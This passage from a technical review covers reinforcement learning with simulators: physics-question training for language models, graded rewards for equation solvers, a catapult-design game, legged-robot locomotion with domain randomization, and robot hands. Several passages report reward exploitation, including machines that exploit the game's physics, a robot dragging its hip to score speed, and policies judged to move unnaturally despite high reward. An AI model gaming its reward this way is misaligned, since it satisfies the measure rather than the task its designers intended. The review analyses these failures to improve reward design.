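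Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues blame the clipping in GRPO, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information. One such habit is writing code while reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers doing this rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

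Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead blame memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but it never did so on a newer test. When they trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards steadily helped and random ones did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the explanation, at least for its own training data, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the outcome depends on the starting model and the prompt. Even when the problems were strings of random tokens, results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included a mathematics instruction.

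Much of the apparent gain from training could also come from better prompts and answer parsing alone. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined seven popular papers and found that most had understated how well the models did before training.

These effects could explain some of Sim2Reason's improvement on MATH-500, from 78.4% to 82.8%, but they explain its Olympiad results less well. Sim2Reason starts from models already trained to follow instructions, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that unreliable rewards produced only marginal gains in a model of that kind. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these effects arise mainly when the model is already good at the task, and a 3B model that solves 6% of Olympiad questions does not meet that condition.

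Sim2Reason's own experiments with that 3B model also count against the idea that any reward would do. Each row below is a separate training run:

| Training | Olympiad score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Reverse questions | 5.8% |
| Symbolic questions | 7.5% |
| Numeric questions, shortcuts left in | 7.1% |
| Human-written mathematics problems | 10.0% |
| Mathematics and simulated questions mixed | 10.4% |
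| Numeric questions, shortcuts removed | 13.2% |

The reverse questions helped less than the numeric ones, which suggests that the update rule alone did not produce the gain. The shortcut filter also appears to matter, since most of the improvement disappears without it. But these differences amount to only four to six questions.

The mathematics row suggests a more serious rival explanation, that real reinforcement learning on any quantitative problems would help. Ordinary mathematics training achieved more than half of the gain without a simulator. At 32B, the simulator's advantage disappears. Two models that other groups trained on mathematics, DAPO-32B and LIMO-32B, scored 24.7% and 25.5% on the Olympiad questions, compared with Sim2Reason's 25.2%. Another model, trained on over 5,000 human-written physics problems, scored 38.6% to Sim2Reason's 40.0%, a difference of one question. These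 comparisons are loose because the training methods differ. They suggest that simulated questions can replace human-written ones, which is useful where human-written questions are scarce, but not that the engine teaches physics that other training can't.

### Partial credit for equation solvers

In Sim2Reason, an answer that is 6% off earns as little as nonsense. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, give partial credit instead. Their models write programs that solve partial differential equations, the kind that describe heat flow or water waves. The verifier runs each program on hidden test cases and compares the output with a reference solution from a trusted solver. The reward is

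$$R = V \cdot e^{-L_{\text{traj}}/T_{\text{traj}}} \cdot e^{-L_{\text{phys}}/T_{\text{phys}}}$$

*V* is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. $L_{\text{traj}}$ is the relative error against the reference, and $T_{\text{traj}}$ sets how quickly the credit falls as that error grows. With $T_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$, a program keeps 90% of the credit at 1% error, 37% at 10% error, and less than 1% at 50% error. Cai and colleagues derive this formula by treating the credit as the probability of passing a test with a random tolerance.

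The last factor concerns the residual, which measures how badly a solution violates the equation. The verifier compares the program's residual with that of the reference, which is not quite zero, and penalises a difference in either direction. It does not simply reward a small residual, because an output of zero everywhere satisfies many equations perfectly.

An untrained model almost never writes a working solver, so the models first learn by imitation from a collection covering 71 standard numerical methods and eight families of equations. They are then trained with GRPO, which computes each program's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the others in its group. If the reward only checks whether a program runs, learning stops once all eight programs in a group run, because they all get the same reward. A graded reward still gives accurate programs higher scores than poor ones.

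Training a 7B model with *V* alone gave a single-attempt pass rate of 58%, and adding the accuracy factor raised it to 71%. On ten equations that the model had not trained on, the rate rose from 3% to 10%. The experiment shows that accuracy is worth rewarding, but its pass/fail reward contained no information about accuracy. A fair test of grading would compare it with a pass/fail reward that has an error threshold, like Sim2Reason's 5%.

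Grading also has a drawback when combined with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the scale of the differences. If eight excellent programs have scores evenly spaced from 0.990 to 0.997, the best still gets an advantage of about +1.5 and the worst about −1.5. Training then strongly favors the higher-scoring programs, even though the differences in score may be smaller than the reference solver's error.

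With the complete reward, the 7B model passed on 68% of single attempts and a 14B model on 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model from 2025, passed on 24% without a chance to debug its code. The 7B model's skill carried over to some new equations. Given eight attempts, it always solved an equation that combines flow, diffusion and a chemical reaction, which it had never solved after imitation alone. But it struggled with flow and diffusion without the reaction, which ought to be easier.

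### Closing loopholes in a catapult contest

When a model can design an object freely, the reward needs more safeguards against exploitation. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) have language models build machines in Besiege, a computer game about medieval siege engines. The model writes a list of parts, such as wheels, hinges and weights, and states where each one attaches. The game then assembles the machine and simulates it under a fixed control schedule.

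One task is to build a machine that throws a boulder as far as possible. If the reward were only the distance the boulder travels, a cart that carries it or a ramp that lets it roll could score well without throwing it. Zhang and colleagues use three rules to prevent this. A wall surrounds the building area, a machine scores zero unless the boulder rises above 3 metres, and the reward is the boulder's maximum height multiplied by its horizontal distance.

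Multiplying height by distance replaces one distortion with a milder one. Without air resistance, a projectile goes farthest on level ground when its launch angle θ is 45 degrees. For a given launch speed, height times distance is proportional to sin³θ cos θ, which peaks at 60 degrees. The reward therefore favours throws that go 50% higher and 13% less far than the longest throw.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B first on about 10,000 example machines and then with GRPO on this reward. They generated 50 machines from the model before and after all training:

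| | Valid machines | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing, before | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 |
| Throwing, after | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 |
| Driving, before | 46 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| Driving, after | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

The best scores rose sharply, but the averages and the number of valid machines barely changed. In the throwing task, one machine's score of 7.14 accounts for nearly all of the average over 50 attempts (7.14 / 50 ≈ 0.14), so the trained model produced about one working catapult in those 50 attempts.

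Zhang and colleagues reply that the best machine is what matters in design, because an engineer can simulate many candidates and build only the winner. That is reasonable if the simulator is accurate, but picking the top score from many candidates also favours designs that benefit from the simulator's errors. They note that some odd-looking machines scored well by exploiting the game's physical dynamics, and warn against treating the results as evidence of real engineering ability.

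Training also narrowed the range of designs. In a run without the example machines, the average number of edits needed to turn one machine's structure into another's fell from about 11 early in training to about 2 at the end. Catapults built by human players differed by about 16 edits. The model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of a design it already had and rarely found a new mechanism.

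### Simulated scenes as lessons

A simulator's answers can also train a model without serving as rewards. *Synthetic Physics as Supervision* uses 14,597 simulated scenes of solid objects and fluids to train Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that takes images as well as text. In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce correct answers taken from the simulator's state. Its score on PhysBench, a test of visual physics reasoning with 9,786 questions, rose from 40.7% to 47.6%, a gain of 6.9 points. A second stage used GRPO with rewards from the simulator and brought the total gain to 7.0 points. The extra 0.1 point is about ten questions, too few to distinguish from chance, although the second stage improved answers about relationships between objects, which the training had not covered. The two stages cost less than $30 in total.

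Sim2Reason found the opposite. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained their 32B model to imitate 200,000 solutions by OpenAI models, its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 25.2%. They suspect that imitation pulled the model too far from its original behaviour and made it forget general skills. The model in the visual study copied short facts about a scene, while the one in Sim2Reason copied another model's full reasoning, so the two studies don't settle which method is better. But the visual study does show that simulated data can improve a model without reinforcement learning.

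## Walking robots trained in simulation

Walking is the clearest success of zero-shot transfer. Since 2019, four-legged robots trained entirely in simulation have crossed mud, snow and rubble that their simulators could not represent, and humanoids now learn to walk in much the same way.

Several features of walking make it well suited to training in simulation. A short program can score every moment of a simulated rollout from the robot's speed, tilt and foot contacts. The robot consists mostly of rigid links, which physics engines represent well. It can walk without cameras, using only joint sensors and an inertial sensor, so differences between simulated and real images don't matter. Small errors also matter less than in a task like inserting a peg, where missing the hole by two centimetres means failure. If a walking robot's foot lands two centimetres off target, the next step can make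 up for it.

### The reward

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, list a typical reward in full, for a two-legged robot with six joints. Its largest term pays the robot for moving at the commanded velocity:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_c - v\rVert^2}{0.25\,\max(\lVert v_c\rVert,1)^2}\right)$$

Here $v_c$ is the commanded horizontal velocity and $v$ is the actual velocity. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second scores 1.28 and one standing still scores 0.03. The robot also gets up to 0.75 for turning at the commanded rate and 1 for keeping at least one foot on the ground.

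Twelve penalties then discourage motions that would be useless or damaging on real hardware, such as large torques, sudden changes of action, and contact between the ground and anything but the feet. Most are small. Leaning by 10 degrees lowers the reward by 0.15, and a torque of 20 newton-metres at all six joints lowers it by 0.024. If the penalties for moving are too large, the robot may learn to stand still.

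### Thousands of robots at once

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics processor, all controlled by the same policy. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty minutes. Earlier policies for rough terrain had taken 12 to 120 hours to train.

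Each robot contributes a short stretch of experience between policy updates. With more robots, each stretch can be shorter for the same amount of data. But learning suffered when the stretches fell below 25 steps, or half a second, because they were too short to connect actions with their consequences.

The robots also progressed through levels of difficulty, starting on easy ground. A robot moved up a level if it walked off its eight-metre square of terrain, and down a level if it covered less than half the commanded distance. On stairs, for example, the height of each step increased from 5 to 20 centimetres as the levels got harder.

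### Randomizing the physics

Each simulated robot can have slightly different physics. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) was an early paper to describe this idea for camera images. It proposed that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variation.

Simulations for training walking robots mostly vary mechanical properties. Rudin and colleagues randomized the friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 and pushed each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies many more properties, including the robot's body mass, centre of mass, foot size and motor strength, and the delay before the motors act. It also delays the robot's terrain readings by up to 60 milliseconds.

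### A learned model of the motors

Motors are harder to simulate than rigid links. ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, has 12 joints, each driven through a spring. The torque at a joint depends on the spring, the motor's own controller and several software delays.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a small neural network instead of equations to model the robot's motors. They moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes and collected over a million measurements, because each of the 12 identical motors produced 400 readings per second. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from its velocity and its distance from the target position, using the current values and those from 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. On motions produced by trained walking policies, its average error was about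 1 newton-metre, compared with 5.7 for an idealised motor model that assumes any torque is delivered instantly.

Hwangbo and colleagues repeated the training with the idealised motor and, separately, with equations they had tuned for over a week. With either policy, the real robot could not take a step without falling. Its legs shook violently, probably because the delays in the models were wrong.

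A delay can cause shaking. Suppose a controller cancels the whole error in a joint's position at every step. The error disappears at once if the controller reads the current position, but if the reading is one step old, an error of 1 becomes 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and repeats this pattern forever. A policy trained without the delay does not learn to avoid such corrections.

### A teacher that sees the true state

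A simulator has data on how slippery the ground is and exactly where the robot's feet touch it. Training can use this information, even though a blind robot doesn't have it when running the finished policy.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a teacher policy that received the true shape of the terrain and the true contact forces. They then trained a student to imitate it using only a history of readings from the robot's own sensors. When they trained a policy directly by reinforcement learning on the same sensor history, it failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time.

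Dai and colleagues train both at once. One network compresses the simulator's hidden information into a short list of numbers, $z^t$, and another tries to produce the same list, $z^s$, from the sensor history. The student minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z^s - z^t\rVert^2\big]$$

and both lists feed the same network for choosing actions. The student can recover only what its history reveals. It can infer that the floor is slippery from a foot that has just slid, but it can't detect a patch of ice ahead.

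### From ANYmal to humanoids

With the 2019 policies, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, up from its previous record of 1.2, and could get up after a fall. One policy kept the robot walking on flat ground for five minutes under random commands without a failure. The policies continued to work for more than three months, even with a new drive whose spring was three times stiffer.

Lee and colleagues' 2020 policy controlled two robots without a failure through four 60-minute missions in an underground competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It also walked with a 10-kilogram load, 23% of the robot's weight, although training had never included a load. When a step trapped a foot, the robot lifted the foot higher, which nobody had programmed it to do.

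By 2025 the approach had reached commercial humanoids. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained its Figure 02 robot to walk by simulating thousands of copies with different physical parameters, which produced years of experience in a few hours. Part of the reward is for matching recorded examples of human walking, so that the robot lands on its heels and swings its arms. Other terms cover speed, power use and resistance to shoves. On the real robot, a feedback loop corrects the motor torques about a thousand times per second to compensate for errors in the motor simulation.

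Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual tuning. That is good evidence that the policy tolerates small differences between robots, but the company gave no fall rates or comparison with another controller. Dai and colleagues test their two-legged robot in more extreme conditions, with a load of up to 80% of its weight and on an oiled floor. They adapt the policy to these conditions with real data, because a fixed range of randomization may not cover them.

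### DrEureka: comparing ways to randomize

These successes depended on many factors, so they don't show how much randomization contributed. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more controlled comparison. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 write both the reward function and the randomization ranges for training a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to run at 2 metres per second. They then measured the robot's real speed on a five-metre track.

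The system first searches for a reward. GPT-4 writes several candidates as code, and the system trains a policy on each and returns the results to GPT-4 for the next round. The prompt includes a safety instruction to keep movement steady and smooth. The system then changes one physical parameter at a time and records the values at which the resulting policy still succeeds. The ranges of these values form the physics prior, an estimate of the conditions the policy can handle. Finally, GPT-4 chooses narrower ranges within the prior, and the system trains new policies on them.

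| Reward | Randomization | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| Same | Random ranges within the prior | 0.98 |
| Same | Human-designed ranges | 1.35 |
| Same | Full range of the prior | 1.43 |
| Same | GPT-4's ranges within the prior | 1.66 |
| Same | GPT-4's ranges without a prior | 0.09 |
| Same | GPT-4's ranges within an uninformative prior | 0.08 |
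| Human-designed | Human-designed ranges | 1.32 |

The second row shows that the robot could walk without randomization as long as the reward came from a prompt with the safety instruction, so the first row doesn't prove that a policy needs randomization. The other reward favoured speed, smooth actions and little rotation, but ignored the height of the body. In simulation, the robot trained with it learned to drag three feet and its hip along the ground, and ran at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.70 for the policy trained with the safer reward. With the faster policy, the real robot fell on its face at the starting line, so simulated speed was a poor basis for choosing between the two.

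The safer reward multiplies the score for speed by scores for height, posture, joint limits and smoothness. A robot whose body is 20 centimetres too low therefore loses 63% of the total reward, however fast it runs.

The remaining rows with this reward differ only in the randomization. Good ranges raised the average speed from 1.21 to 1.66 metres per second, while bad ranges gave a much lower average than no randomization. Without the prior, 15 of the 16 settings GPT-4 proposed produced jerky or dangerous policies, many of which triggered the robot's motor protection. Ma and colleagues scored all 15 as zero, so the one remaining policy must have run at about 1.4 metres per second. The result was the same when GPT-4 received an uninformative prior, which included centres of mass up to ten metres from their normal position.

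The best of the 16 DrEureka policies reached 1.83 metres per second, but Ma and colleagues identified it by testing all of them on the real robot, so the average of 1.66 is fairer to compare with the human design's 1.32. That comparison is still imperfect because the human-designed policy had trained for a range of speeds and the DrEureka policies for only one.

Ma and colleagues also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, which their simulator could represent only as a rigid sphere. The robot stayed balanced for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds on the real, bouncy ball. The simulated trials were harder in that they included pushes and a wide range of physical parameters. In the laboratory, a person also held the robot on a horizontal leash to keep it in the area.

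Later work has extended the approach and shown some of its limits. Li and colleagues describe Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes the training terrain, and CurricuLLM, in which it divides a task into a sequence of easier ones. A simulated humanoid trained with CurricuLLM followed speed commands with an error of 0.46 metres per second, compared with 0.41 with a human-designed reward and 1.13 with a reward that the language model wrote in one attempt.

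BIRD, a comparison that the same survey covers, reran six published methods for automatic reward design with equal budgets. One method did best on most tests, but most of the other differences were within the margin of error. As with the dragging hip, a high simulated score did not guarantee a sensible gait. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

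### Why randomization can work in theory

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on the shortfall of a policy trained with domain randomization. The shortfall is the difference between the policy's return on the real system and the best return any policy could get there, which is not the same as the performance gap.

Suppose the simulator has *M* versions with different physical parameters. Each rollout of *H* steps uses one version, chosen at random, and the policy doesn't know which. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

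- The real system is one of the *M* versions.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return across the versions.
- In every version, the robot can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average, if it acts well.

The shortfall of the randomized policy is then at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

The first part of the proof is short. Let $V_m(\pi)$ be the return of policy π in version *m*, and $V_m^*$ the best possible return there. Suppose that some policy $\hat\pi$ has a shortfall of at most *C* in every version. The randomized policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average return, so

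$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[V_m^* - V_m(\pi_{\text{DR}})\big] \;\leq\; \sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[V_m^* - V_m(\hat\pi)\big] \;\leq\; MC$$

No shortfall can be negative, so the shortfall in the real system is at most the total, *MC*. The next step is to find a policy $\hat\pi$ with a small *C*. If the versions differ clearly, $\hat\pi$ can begin with actions that reveal which version it is in, then switch to the best policy for that version. If some versions are nearly identical, Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that learns while it acts, whose loss grows roughly as √*H*.

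The worst possible shortfall grows in proportion to *H*, so growth with √*H* is an improvement. Ignoring the logarithm, a rollout four times as long has twice the total shortfall and half the shortfall per step. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can do better than √*H* growth in the worst case.

The bound gives little information about short rollouts. With *M* = 10, *D* = 10, rewards of at most 1 per step and a constant factor of 1, it falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, or about nine hours of walking for a policy that acts 50 times per second.

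### Why the policy needs memory

The argument depends on the policy being able to remember earlier steps. Suppose a robot trains on two floors, one grippy and one slippery, that look identical to its sensors at any single moment. Each floor requires a different gait. The right gait earns a reward of 1 per step, and the wrong one earns nothing. A policy without memory can at best choose at random and lose half the reward on each floor. A policy with memory can try one gait for ten steps and switch if it isn't working, so it loses at most ten points, however long the rollout.

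The student in Lee and colleagues' experiment uses its sensor history in this way. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that policies given an estimate of the hidden physics did better than ordinary randomized ones, both on a control benchmark and on a real robot arm that pushes a box. But Rudin and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried several ways of adding memory to let the policy track the state of the motors. Their policy already received the robot's speed and the height of the surrounding terrain, and friction was the only physical parameter they varied.

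Real walking also violates the theorem's assumptions. A robot that breaks in a fall can't return to its earlier states, so *D* is infinite and the shortfall can grow in proportion to *H*. Lee and colleagues trained only on rigid ground, so none of their simulators contained mud or snow, yet the policy handled both. The theorem can't explain this. A plausible explanation is that soft ground affects a blind robot mainly through slips and unexpected resistance, which it had already met in other forms in training.

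For linear systems with quadratic costs, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that randomization improves with data as fast as the best possible method if the range of parameters is well chosen. With little data, a controller designed to tolerate model error does better. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the system stable throughout training, but leaves nonlinear systems, such as walking robots, to future work.

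### The cost of randomizing too widely

Wider ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but less of the training then takes place in conditions like the real ones. In Chen and colleagues' theorem for continuous ranges, the main part of the bound on the loss is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. If an engineer doubles the ranges of five independent parameters, this probability falls by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and that part of the bound grows 32-fold. The actual loss may grow much less, since the bound is only an upper limit.

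Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 10 when the friction coefficient is above 0.5 and nothing below that, while a slow shuffle earns 7 everywhere. If training draws friction uniformly between 0.5 and 1.25, the policy learns the fast gait. If the range is 0 to 1.25, the fast gait succeeds only 60% of the time and earns 6 on average, so the policy learns to shuffle. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.8, it then earns 3 points less than it would with the fast gait. A policy with memory could start with the shuffle and speed up if its first steps indicated enough friction.

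DrEureka's results fit this account. Training on the full range of its prior, which included friction coefficients up to 10, gave a speed of 1.43 metres per second, compared with 1.66 for the narrower ranges GPT-4 chose. Training on the full range also made the real robot use more torque than it needed.

Dai and colleagues collect data from the robot under the new conditions instead of widening the ranges. They record it walking with several policies, because one alone would cover too few situations. They then fit a model of its dynamics to the recordings and continue training inside that model.

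### How accurate a simulator must be

Benjamin Recht, who coauthored the earlier result on controllers designed from a wrong model, argues in *Reticulating Splines* that nobody can say in advance how accurate a simulator has to be. Engineers generally believe that a very simple model is enough if the controller can act quickly and forcefully, but they can't quantify "enough" without trying. Recht cites a study of autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one. On the other hand, two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave very differently once a controller acts on them. Engineers rarely know beforehand which parts of a model have to be accurate.

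ANYmal could walk on real ground despite training on a crude simulation of it, because the robot could sense a slip and react. An inaccurate motor model, however, made it fail, because the motors are part of the feedback loop and a delay in them disrupts every correction.

Measurements can't always determine how a robot responds to its controls, because an expensive robot always runs with a controller switched on. Take a system whose next position is $ax + bu$, where $x$ is the current position and $u$ the control. If the controller always applies $u = -0.5x$, then $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$ produce the same recordings as $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, since in both cases each position is 0.7 times the last. If an engineer then switches to $u = -2.5x$, the second system's position shrinks toward zero, because it is multiplied by −0.5 at every step, but the first system's is multiplied by −1.3 and grows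 without limit.

Randomization is a natural response to this ambiguity, but it requires choosing which values to draw and how often. Recht points out that it isn't clear what the right distribution of friction coefficients would mean. He also warns that testing errors independently can make an unstable system look safe, because certain combinations are much more dangerous than any single error. DrEureka's prior has this weakness, since it changes one parameter at a time. Recht writes that in practice, engineers deploy the robot, see what goes wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator and train again.

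## Robot hands and arms trained in simulation

Training in simulation worked for walking before it worked for handling objects. Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *FetchMan* that a walking robot usually touches only the floor, and only with its feet. A robot that handles objects must make and break contact with things that move, and it usually has to find them in camera images.

### Why objects are harder

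A robot hand turning a block touches it at several points at once, and the friction at each point affects whether the block turns, slides or falls. Unlike a walking robot that slips, a hand that drops the block can't recover.

Physics engines simplify these contacts. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay on robotics, notes that in a close-up of a MuJoCo simulation, a robot's fingers sit slightly inside the jar they are gripping. A policy can learn to rely on that overlap and then fail with a real jar. Soft things such as fabric, food and cardboard are harder to simulate, and the essay says no engine does so faithfully yet. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a cloth modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500.

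The objects and goals in handling tasks also vary far more than the floors a robot walks on. One formula for speed and posture can score almost any walk, but each handling task needs its own test of success. For example, Ai2, an American research institute, counts a simulated object as placed in a bowl if the bowl supports at least half of the object's weight and has moved no more than 10 centimetres. The simulator also needs models of the objects. Ai2's library MolmoSpaces contains over 230,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 objects and 42 million ways to grasp them, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*.

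### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI had no such library in 2018 and chose a task that needed only one object at a time. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. Each time the hand reached a target, it got a new one, until it dropped the block. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target. The policy also got 5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the block.

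The simulation was crude. It applied torque directly to the joints, although tendons move the real fingers, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose not to use the hand's touch sensors because they could not simulate the readings realistically. Each sensor measures the pressure of a fluid inside a fingertip, which changes with the weather and the shape of the contact as well as the force. The policy instead used the positions of the fingertips and the block, which cameras could measure.

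To compensate for the errors, they randomized the physics, as engineers do for walking robots. Masses varied from 50% to 150% of their estimated values and friction from 70% to 130%. The policy had a memory, so it could use its first movements to estimate how heavy the block was or how fast a finger could move.

A separate network estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. It learned from simulated images with random lighting, colours, textures and camera positions. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, measured how much this visual randomization matters in the follow-up project, which used a Rubik's cube:

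| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 6.5° | 7.8° | 6 mm |
| Not randomized | 4.0° | 128.8° | 69 mm |

Without randomization, the network estimated orientation more accurately in simulated images, but on real images it did no better than random guessing, which would be wrong by 126.5° on average.

### Automatic domain randomization

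OpenAI spent months adjusting the randomization ranges by hand, and the resulting policy was fragile. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy after changing the hardware and the simulator, its average fell from 18.8 consecutive targets to 4.0. They therefore developed automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

Each physical parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and the simulator draws its value uniformly between them. At the start, both limits equal the value measured on the real robot, so there is only one simulated world. Most rollouts then serve as ordinary training, while the rest test the limits:

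1. The algorithm picks one parameter and one of its limits at random, for instance the upper limit of friction.
2. It sets friction to exactly that limit, draws all other parameters from their current ranges, and runs the policy.
3. After enough such rollouts, it averages the number of targets the policy reached.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outward by a small step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit inward. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.

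Unlike DrEureka's one-at-a-time tests, this tries each limit in combination with varied values of everything else.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the spread of the *d* parameters by the average logarithm of their ranges, where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the limits of parameter *i*:

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\big)$$

The longest run reached *H* = 0.393. A policy trained with hand-set ranges could handle a spread of at most *H* = −0.348. The difference of 0.741 means the automatic ranges were, on geometric average across the parameters, about 2.1 times as wide (e^0.741).

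The block task shows how much this helped. The scores are average numbers of targets in a row, up to a maximum of 50, with ten trials on the real hand for each policy:

| Policy | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-set ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
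| New policy, automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because those policies differ only in their ranges. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation but reached a fifth as many targets in reality. Akkaya and colleagues also found that new policies learned much more slowly when trained on wide ranges from the beginning than when the ranges widened gradually.

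For the Rubik's cube, an ordinary solving program worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy succeeded 60% of the time on easier scrambles, which take 15 face rotations to solve, and 20% of the time on the hardest, which take 26. If every rotation is equally likely to succeed, a 20% success rate over 26 rotations implies about 94% for each one, so the hand was fairly reliable at single rotations but not at long sequences.

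These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles as well, the success rates fell to 20% and 0%.

### MolmoBot: copying scripted robots

The hand took a lot of resources to learn one task with one object. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes Ai2's MolmoBot, which learned to pick up and place many kinds of objects in many rooms. It learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

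The demonstrations came from scripted planners inside the simulator, which gives them the exact position of every object. A planner chooses a grasp from a precomputed list, excluding any that would cause a collision or that the arm can't reach, and moves the arm through fixed phases such as approach, grasp, lift and place. If the object slips, the planner starts again, so the data include recoveries from mistakes. The simulator then checks the outcome, and the system keeps only successful rollouts, so the check is used to filter the training data instead of as a reward.

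The result was 1.7 million demonstrations in 94,200 environments, with about 11,400 objects to move and 9,400 containers and other things to place them in or beside. The demonstrations amount to 5,704 hours of robot experience. Generating them took about 6,500 hours of graphics processor time and cost one or two cents per demonstration. Lighting, textures, friction and camera positions varied throughout.

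MolmoBot itself is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Ai2 tested it on a real arm in four rooms, with instructions such as "put the banana in the basket". The main rivals were π0 and π0.5, two models from the company Physical Intelligence that had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. Ai2 also trained a copy of π0's design on its own simulated data. The percentages are success rates:

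| Model | Robot data | All rooms (120 trials) | Kitchen only (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| π0's design, retrained by Ai2 | Simulated | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| π0.5 | Real | 39.2% | 63.3% |
| π0 | Real | 9.2% | 20.0% |

The models in the second and fourth rows have the same architecture, so the difference in their results comes mostly from the training data. That is strong evidence that simulated demonstrations can be enough for this kind of task.

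MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 is less clear. In the kitchen, where the outside camera looked over the robot's shoulder as it usually does in π0.5's real-world training data, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 trials and π0.5 in 19. In the other three rooms, MolmoBot succeeded in 82% of trials and π0.5 in 31%. The rooms also contained different objects, but much of the lead probably comes from MolmoBot's tolerance of unusual camera positions. This tolerance is a real advantage, and it is easy to train in simulation because moving a simulated camera takes no physical work.

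Ranjay Krishna, who leads the Ai2 team, told the press that greatly increasing the variety of environments, objects and camera conditions shrinks the reality gap. Ai2's experiments only partly support this. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, adding environments made little difference. Training on more classes of object helped in simulation, but on the real robot the benefit soon levelled off. More demonstrations helped in both. However, each test on the real robot had only 30 trials, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

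MolmoBot did worse at opening doors. A specialised version opened 78% of doors in simulation. On a wheeled robot with two arms, it grasped the handle in four of nine real trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults interrupted five of the nine trials, so the results are weak evidence of how well the policy works.

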